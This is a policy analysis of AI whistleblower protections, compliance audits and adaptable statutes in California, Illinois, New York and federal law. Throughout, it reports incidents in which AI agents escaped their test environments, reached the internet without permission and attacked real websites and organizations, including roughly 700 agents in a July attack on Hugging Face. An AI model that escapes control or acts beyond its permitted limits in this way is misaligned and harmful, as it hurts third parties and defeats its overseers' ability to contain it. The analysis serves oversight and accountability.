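Suppose instead the tests had shown that the model could shut down hospital computers across a state with no human supervising it, and the testers expected more than 50 patients to die. The engineer is almost certainly a covered employee because they helped run the tests. Alder would then violate SB 53 by firing the engineer for sending the results to the attorney general, even if keeping the model in use broke no law. The engineer would lose this protection if any one of several facts were different.

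If the engineer were a contractor, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, although that might depend on the contract. California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. An AI developer might struggle to show that about someone who tests its models full-time. The exclusion is more serious for staff at outside evaluation firms, who are plainly not the developer's employees. In the incidents Anthropic found in its logs, an outside firm running the tests had left an internet connection open. If one of the firm's staff had noticed and told the state, SB 53 would not have stopped a developer from dropping the firm.

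If the testers expected 30 deaths instead of more than 50, the engineer would lose protection too. LawAI objects that under this threshold, a risk of 49 deaths isn't serious enough to report to the government. It calls the threshold unprecedented and points out that New York's general law can cover serious harm to a single person. Test results will seldom support such an exact number. If they were consistent with anything from 10 to 200 deaths, the engineer would have a decent argument for reasonable cause, but few people want to risk their job on that.

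SB 53 does not protect a report to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent. If Alder fired an engineer who had told the attorney general first and a newspaper a week later, it would argue that it did so because of the disclosure to the newspaper. It might well be able to prove that it would have fired anyone who leaked confidential results to the press.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The law's employee protections start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers don't need a safety framework until 2028. Employees therefore can't report a violation of the framework duty in the first year, because the duty won't yet apply.

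The employee section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly copies California's text, including the narrow definition of a covered employee and the anonymous channel with monthly updates. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients and lets employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. It leaves out California's clauses on attorney's fees, burden of proof and injunctions. The penalty clause doesn't mention retaliation, and under another clause the Act creates no right for private people to sue. On its own, the section seems to carry no consequence for a company that ignores it.

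Illinois employees mostly don't need the AI section's protection, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who in good faith report a danger to a government agency or a supervisor. Employees can sue under the Act, and it has no casualty threshold, so the engineer whose tests pointed to 30 deaths could win under it even though the claim would fail under the AI section. SB 315 also amends the Act to protect reports of SB 315 violations.

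SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public-records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but the employee protections are in section 20, and section 30 doesn't deal with reports. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators meant it, but the error could still worry an employee who fears being identified.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act protected both employees and contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), but the final version protects neither. New York's general whistleblower law provides most of the missing protection, though it doesn't require AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. So of the three states, California, where most frontier developers are based, gives their employees the least protection for reporting a lawful danger.

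### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply nationwide to any employer whose work involves AI, whatever its size. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal's best chance of getting a vote. Both original bills were still pending in September 2026, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*.

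The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company who can deal with the problem. They can report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger to be the bill's most important feature.

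Under this definition, a danger counts as an AI violation only if the company also failed to respond to it properly. The Alder engineer's report would meet that requirement, because managers saw the results and kept using the model. An OpenAI employee who went straight to the government in late May would have had more trouble, since the company could have argued that it hadn't yet had time to respond. The definition also leaves out violations of state law. An employee who reported that a developer had ignored its own framework, in violation of SB 53, would have to show that this was also a poor response to a specific danger.

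The bill would protect outside evaluators better than SB 53 does, but less than the word "contractor" suggests. It restrains whoever pays the individual for the work. If an evaluation firm pays the tester, the firm couldn't punish the tester for a report, but the developer could apparently still stop hiring the firm.

A fired employee would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay with interest. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for two years would get $1.6 million in back pay before interest. Employers couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or to force the case into arbitration.

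AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants three additions to the federal bill: a ban on agreements that discourage reports, injunctions while a case is pending, and protection for employees who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. SB 53 already has the first two. The federal bill makes waivers of its rights unenforceable, whereas SB 53 forbids companies from using gag terms in the first place. This difference matters because employees often obey terms that no court would enforce.

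The table applies each law to the hospital example, assuming that Alder's managers already know about the danger and have decided to do nothing.

| Who reports what to whom | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315 and general law) | New York (general law) | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer tells the attorney general that more than 50 people could die | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
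| The same, but the tests point to 30 deaths | Not protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The same as the first row, but the engineer is an independent contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Often protected | Protected |
| The same as the first row, but the engineer tells only a journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report, and the comparison supports that. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) backed the bill but rejected any deal to pass it in exchange for displacing state AI laws, since employees would then have fewer violations to report. Reports of lawful dangers would still be protected under such a deal, but the officials who received them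 would have less power to act.

### Criticisms of SB 53's protections

Amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed protection for contractors from the bill, six days before an Assembly committee considered it. The committee's staff warned that this would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

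According to LawAI, one point in favour of the narrow coverage is that the people responsible for safety incidents are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That is true of the average report, but it isn't a good reason to leave everyone else unprotected. An engineer in another department who sees an agent do something alarming may be the only person to notice. It is an even worse reason to exclude outside evaluators, whose job is to find these risks.

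Business groups made the opposite criticism. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that whistleblower law should stay limited to reports of illegal conduct, because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk and "specific and substantial danger" is subjective. They also argued that existing law already covered AI, but wrongly cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health. The Act protects reports of fraud. Their subjectivity objection is stronger, but a very similar standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have been able to apply it.

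Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the Right to Warn signatories without charge, sees protecting reports about more than illegal activity as the crucial step. SB 53 took that step, and a later legislature could lower the threshold or add contractors by changing a definition. That is a fair defense of SB 53 as a first attempt, but the law still does not help an engineer whose tests point to 30 deaths, which is below its threshold.

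LawAI's most basic objection to SB 53 is that it makes employees bear the burden of disclosing catastrophic dangers. A company that discovers such a danger has no general duty to tell the state promptly, but an employee may report it at some risk to their career. SB 53 does require large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their internal risk assessments, but these can be three months apart.

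Employees would also be better protected if SB 53 required developers to report any specific and substantial danger they found. Hiding such a danger would then be illegal, and Section 1102.5 would protect every employee who reported the concealment, whatever their job. The definition of a covered employee would therefore matter much less.

LawAI also doubts that reports of lawful dangers will lead to anything, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. California's November suit against OpenAI suggests that the attorney general can act anyway, because it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition claims, which can cover conduct that no specific statute forbids. If a court accepts those claims, the office will have a reason to want employees' warnings before an incident as well as after one.

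### What makes people come forward

All of these laws assume that employees will report more if they have less to fear. The evidence for this is thinner than one might expect. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. They tried not to take people's accounts of their own motives at face value, and preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess.

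At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part in 27% of cases. Their organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, and 43% to 57% suffered damage to their careers. The ranges reflect cases with missing information. Four people received death threats. In more than 40% of cases, fear of retaliation had been a reason not to report. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside it. This is a reason to protect external reports even where a company has a good internal channel.

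The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who came forward and succeeded, so it can't show how many others stayed silent or what would have changed their minds. It is also biased toward famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% reported anonymously. The sample is so small that, even if it had fairly represented all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would mean the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. Only about a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations, so the study provides little evidence about dangers that break no rule.

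*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a larger study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, deals better with incentives. The economists examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The economists attribute the difference to money, because health-care fraud often cheats the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. They did not find that employees exposed a larger share of frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened job protection in 2002.

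Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the difference, but it suggests that protection alone may achieve rather little. Government figures also support this conclusion. Whistleblowers' tips led to about 70% of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the matter, and the figure can't show how much of the money the government would have recovered without rewards.

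Whistleblowers who stand to gain money can also be motivated by conscience. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive 15% to 25% of any money recovered, but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons for reporting.

Legislatures will find it hard to reward employees for reporting lawful dangers. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty that results from their tip, but lawful conduct leads to no penalty. The federal bill offers no awards, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually provides them only alongside broad standards for an industry. A legislature could instead pay fixed sums from a public fund, though it would need a way to avoid paying for alarming reports that prove worthless.

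Beri and Baker's other recommendations are easier to follow. They want anonymous reporting, advice for people who aren't sure whether they have good grounds to report, and a whistleblower office with enough staff to process tips. They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, who might lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't provide the advice or the visas, which only the federal government could grant.

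No public evidence yet shows whether SB 53's protections have changed anyone's behavior. No employee, including anyone who saw the agents reach the internet in late May, is publicly known to have used the law's reporting channels in 2026. Some may have done so, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual anonymized summary of employees' reports.

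## Checking what companies disclose

Under SB 53, a large developer writes the safety framework it must follow, holds nearly all the evidence of its compliance, and is the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. When Cal OES concluded that the July intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, it presumably relied mostly on what the companies had chosen to publish or share.

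Tax collection gives some idea of how much checking matters. Like AI companies, taxpayers hold the evidence and report on themselves, but the government writes the rules, and employers and banks send it their own figures. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of income such as wages, which employers also report, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Some of the misreporting comes from bad bookkeeping, and journalists watch AI developers much more closely than people paid in cash. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that companies will report accurately if hardly anyone checks.

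Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. For now, the checks are mostly investigations by the attorney general, outside reviews that companies agree to, and the work of journalists and watchdog groups. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

### What outsiders can tell about compliance

Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the legislative hearing on 10 August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. She wasn't accusing any company of a violation, but if the committee's chair couldn't tell, most other people couldn't either. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for reporting an incident when the law passed. An empty reporting portal could therefore mean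 that companies had nothing to report or that they were ignoring the law.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, or a transparency report for a new model. Only the government can see companies' confidential summaries of internal risk. Outsiders can tell whether a company followed its framework only if the framework contains a specific promise and breaking it would leave public evidence.

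Even then, they may disagree with the company about what it promised. In February, before its September complaint about OpenAI's Astra models, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring any model at that level to have safeguards against its own misbehavior. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do that.

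OpenAI may sincerely have meant that, but it wrote the sentence and then decided what it meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should treat frameworks the same way, and only the attorney general can ask a court to penalize a violation.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most of the companies had not set a numerical limit on how much risk they would accept.

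The study came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether anyone has complied. A low score also isn't a violation. Alder, the invented company that promises one afternoon of testing, would score poorly, for example, and still comply. But grades like these make companies easier to compare.

Journalists have also found things that companies had not published. Mission Local recounts a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. The owner of a hijacked website may notice, but if an agent escapes its test environment without leaving the company's network, a journalist will probably hear about it only from an employee.

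The first Cal OES summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, probably won't reveal which companies complied, because it will be anonymized.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The California Attorney General's complaint offers the clearest evidence that companies can keep a lot private. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of them at most.

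OpenAI's reported replies to the suit, which pointed to the reports it had published, neither denied these figures nor explained the difference.

OpenAI could have left 53 or more incidents unpublished without breaking the law, because SB 53 requires reports of only a few kinds of incident. The total is also a poor measure of danger, since it might include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website alongside the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, that would be more serious, because the disclosure could be misleading.

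### What a subpoena can get

An investigative subpoena lets the attorney general demand documents and answers before filing a lawsuit. If a company withholds material, the state must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company can argue that the request is too broad or covers privileged communications with its lawyers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. Mission Local reports that members of Congress also demanded key records from the company, with little success.

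Now that California has sued, it can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and question witnesses under oath. Discovery may prove to be the most powerful check on OpenAI's account, but it's expensive, it can take years, and the state needs a legal claim to use it.

The attorney general also needs a reason to investigate. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. That is useful, but a lawyer can't tell from reading a company's framework whether staff ran the promised tests properly.

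Officials can get basic facts wrong, too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced several states' demands in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. In fact, the prototype that drove the attack was internal, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report for it.

California says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its published chronology, OpenAI says its staff made the connection themselves and then told Hugging Face. The discrepancy may just be loose drafting, since Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack by then. But it matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, and the two accounts still didn't match four months later.

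### An outside review on the company's terms

The best public account of the July incident came from the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. OpenAI allowed the investigation voluntarily, so it could set limits. Mission Local reports that the company confined it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out late May, when OpenAI staff first saw an agent reach the internet, and the six days between the end of the attack and an alert inside the company.

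The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. They could therefore explain what the agents did but could not judge whether the company should have stopped them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thought they had done a good job but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures."

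OpenAI also gave the investigators $400,000 worth of computing for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model they used to help read the records came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could afford that much computing, so accepting it was reasonable. The choice of model is a bigger concern, because related models may overlook the same things. Ideally, investigators would repeat some of the work with another company's model.

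OpenAI didn't have to allow an outside investigation, and the investigators disclosed the limits they had accepted. A narrow scope probably also helped them publish within a month of agreeing terms. But a company that sets the scope can leave out the questions most likely to embarrass it, and people who hear of an independent investigation may assume it covered the company's own conduct.

### The annual audit in Illinois

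Illinois takes much of this choice away from the company. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. A developer that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

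Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents that the company redacted before publishing. To protect secrets, the company can make the auditor read them on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

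The auditor then writes and signs a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the methods used in the audit. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

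The audit would catch Birch, the invented company that promised a month of outside testing and stopped after two weeks. Alder would pass, because the auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises and the Act sets no minimum for what it must promise. In a case like the July one, a developer couldn't tell the auditor to ignore the events of May if they affected whether the developer had followed its framework. But the auditor might not arrive until months after the attack.

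The statute limits the audit to compliance with section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations". The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor who found an unreported incident wouldn't have to record it as a breach of that duty. The incident could still appear in the audit report indirectly, because a framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

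The state isn't entitled to the full report either. The agency and the attorney general can see the version "with redactions" on request. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some. But nothing in the audit provisions requires a company to provide one. A company could redact the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's review of its research, and the attorney general might then need a subpoena to see what the auditor found.

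### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

There is good experimental evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their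 pollution.

Illinois could adopt part of this system with few administrative changes. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could test the same chimney, because two competent AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company had followed a vague framework.

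Finding enough auditors may be a more immediate problem. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist." Accounting firms can run audits and safety researchers can test models, but few organizations have much experience with both. When the bill passed, MultiState estimated in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the AI safety community had about a year and a half to build the expertise.

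### California's rules for auditors

California has instead started by regulating auditors, through two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither bill requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

The first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose the tests and methods they plan to use, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending or removing organizations that mislead it, have conflicts of interest or do careless work.

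The second bill, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of compliance with SB 53 would presumably count. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

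| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the law sets up | A compulsory audit of the developer's compliance | State designation for expert auditors | A registry that auditors must join |
| Main date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
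| What can happen to a bad auditor | The Act sets no penalty for auditors | Loss of designation | Removal and referral for enforcement |

SB 813 does give companies one reason to get an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court can treat an audit that followed a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits might think the audit is worth the price.

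The governor's office called the two laws the nation's first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. WilmerHale also describes SB 1119, a law Newsom signed the next day that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. California won't make frontier developers pay for similar audits of their promises about catastrophic risk.

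### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter to the bill's author. Its main worry was that a company could have to satisfy different auditors using different methods in each place it operates, since international bodies are still developing standards for AI audits. The Alliance also thought it was too early for California to approve auditors when the state had not decided which uses of AI needed an audit.

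SB 813 partly addresses the reasonable worry about fragmentation. The agency must, "to the extent practicable", align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar requirements, so one audit might serve in both Illinois and California. The complaint about timing is weaker. Illinois first decided who needed an audit and may find too few people able to do one, which is an argument for preparing auditors in advance.

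The letter makes a better point about quality. SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have minimum experience or be accredited by a recognized body, so a state designation could make a mediocre auditor look trustworthy. The agency could add these requirements to its criteria, but it doesn't have to.

The Alliance instead recommends risk-management programs and impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own products. These may well make products safer, but they don't solve the verification problem, because the company would still be judging its own work. OpenAI is a member of the Alliance but supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

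California may soon make audits mandatory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Any such requirement will depend on a small group of experts who move between the companies and the bodies that check them. After working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, for example, one writer joined Cal OES, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Stricter rules against such moves would make auditors more independent, but would leave audit firms with fewer qualified people to hire in the first few years.

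## Laws written to be updated

California's SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to decide what makes someone competent to audit an AI developer. Legislators often postpone decisions in this way when they expect a technology to change. They can also use broad wording, rely on standards that other bodies keep current, require regular reviews, or make a law expire. Each of these methods can stop a statute from going out of date, but all have drawbacks.

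### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 75 miles an hour, fixes in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, sets an aim and leaves whoever applies it to decide what that requires in each case. Such a duty needs no amendment when cars get faster or safer.

The drawback of a standard is that people may not know what it requires until they are in court. From late 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its highways, and drivers only had to be "reasonable and prudent". A police officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but gave no opinion on what speed would have been legal. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), Montana's supreme court reversed the conviction because the law was too vague, and the legislature brought back numerical limits the next year. A criminal law that only banned "unreasonably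 dangerous" AI testing could fail for the same reason. Courts accept more vagueness in civil law, so negligence law doesn't need a list of forbidden acts.

Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often a situation comes up. Legislators work out a rule once, whereas courts and lawyers have to work out what a standard requires in every case. Rules therefore suit things that millions of people do in much the same way, such as driving. Frontier developers are few and work differently from one another, which favors a standard such as reasonable care. But courts give a standard its content by deciding cases, so this argument is weaker if an early case could be a catastrophe.

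### Letting others fill in the details

A legislature can set a broad duty and let an agency write the precise rules, which the agency can later revise without a new statute. This works only if the agency revises them. In 1971 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals, mostly from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. In 1989 it tried to update hundreds of the limits at once. A federal appeals court struck down all the new limits in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), because the agency hadn't shown for each substance that the new limit was feasible and addressed a significant risk. Most of the 1971 limits stayed in force.

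A law that borrows an outside standard can become outdated. The hygienists kept revising their list, but the law had adopted the 1968 version. A statute can instead refer to whatever version is current, but then a private body can change people's legal duties without a vote by any legislator or official. Companies often employ the experts who write such standards, so the regulated industry may gain a good deal of influence over the law.

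SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The requirement stays current because the company has to address new standards as they appear, but SB 53 doesn't specify how closely the company must follow them.

### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires someone to examine a law on a fixed schedule. It costs little and makes it harder for a legislature to forget an obsolete definition, but the legislature can still ignore the findings.

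An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law. It also weakens the case for waiting, which rests partly on the assumption that a mistaken law is hard to undo. Legislators risk less by acting early if a bad statute will expire after five years unless they renew it.

Good statutes lapse in the same way. A federal program begun in 2007 required chemical plants that terrorists might target to assess their security and admit inspectors. Congress had to renew it periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to do so, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the program lapsed. More than 3,000 high-risk sites no longer had to comply. An AI law with an expiry date would face the same risk, and companies that disliked it could lobby for delay instead of having to win a repeal vote.

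### What 10^26 operations was meant to capture

President Biden used the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that required some developers to report to the federal government. The threshold was probably higher than the computation used to train any model then available. It was meant to cover the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had yet seen, while leaving universities and small companies alone. Developers can also estimate computation before training starts, which they can't do with most measures of danger.

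Training a conventional language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13).

Developers have several ways to build a similar model with less computation. Many newer designs use only some of their parameters to process each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, training it on the same text would require about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the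 computation two years later.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model may pick up much of the large one's ability while using far fewer than 10^26 training operations. The stricter bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this with a separate test for distilled models.

The threshold counts only the operations used to make a model, not the computation the finished model uses while it works. This omission matters more now that developers can get better results by letting models reason for longer or by running many copies. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, but the threshold would have been the same for one agent.

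There is already some evidence that the threshold is in the wrong place. When Anthropic searched its logs, it found that one of the models that had broken into a real organization's systems was not a frontier model. The threshold still covers the companies people worry about most, because they train models well above it, but it doesn't cover everything dangerous that those companies run.

Bommasani and colleagues advised California to plan for such problems by providing ways to replace the measure as well as change the number. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review each year how the law defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer, and recommend any changes, but only the legislature can make them.

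A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation. That would have been faster, but the official who sues developers would also have decided which companies the law covered. New York lets the office that administers the RAISE Act write regulations. But an agency normally can't change a number in a statute, so changing the threshold there would probably require a new law too.

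### Newsom's executive orders

After the July incident, Newsom acted before the first of these reviews. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order, a governor's instruction to state agencies. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes in state law. They had to propose ways to require outside evaluation, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for shutting models down in an emergency. They also had to consider how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

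Much of this came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill included the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the reporting of some failures of control that hurt nobody. The order did not call for SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The order also directed agencies to speed up their work on the two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom signed another AI order on 30 September, unrelated to safety. It makes "artificial intelligence" the state's permanent name for the technology (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

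The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, went further than the September order. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, order a shutdown in an emergency, and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also license auditors, consider assigning them to companies, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

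| | SB 53 (in force) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | The company's own framework | Reasonable care | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audits | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No requirement | The company must be able to do it | The company must be able to do it, and the state can order it |

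Some of these changes would have made little difference in July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced it the next day, so a 48-hour deadline would not have sped up disclosure. The state also could not have ordered a shutdown in time, because the attack had ended a week before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The wider definition of an incident is more promising. If it covered any agent that reached the internet against the rules, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff saw in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

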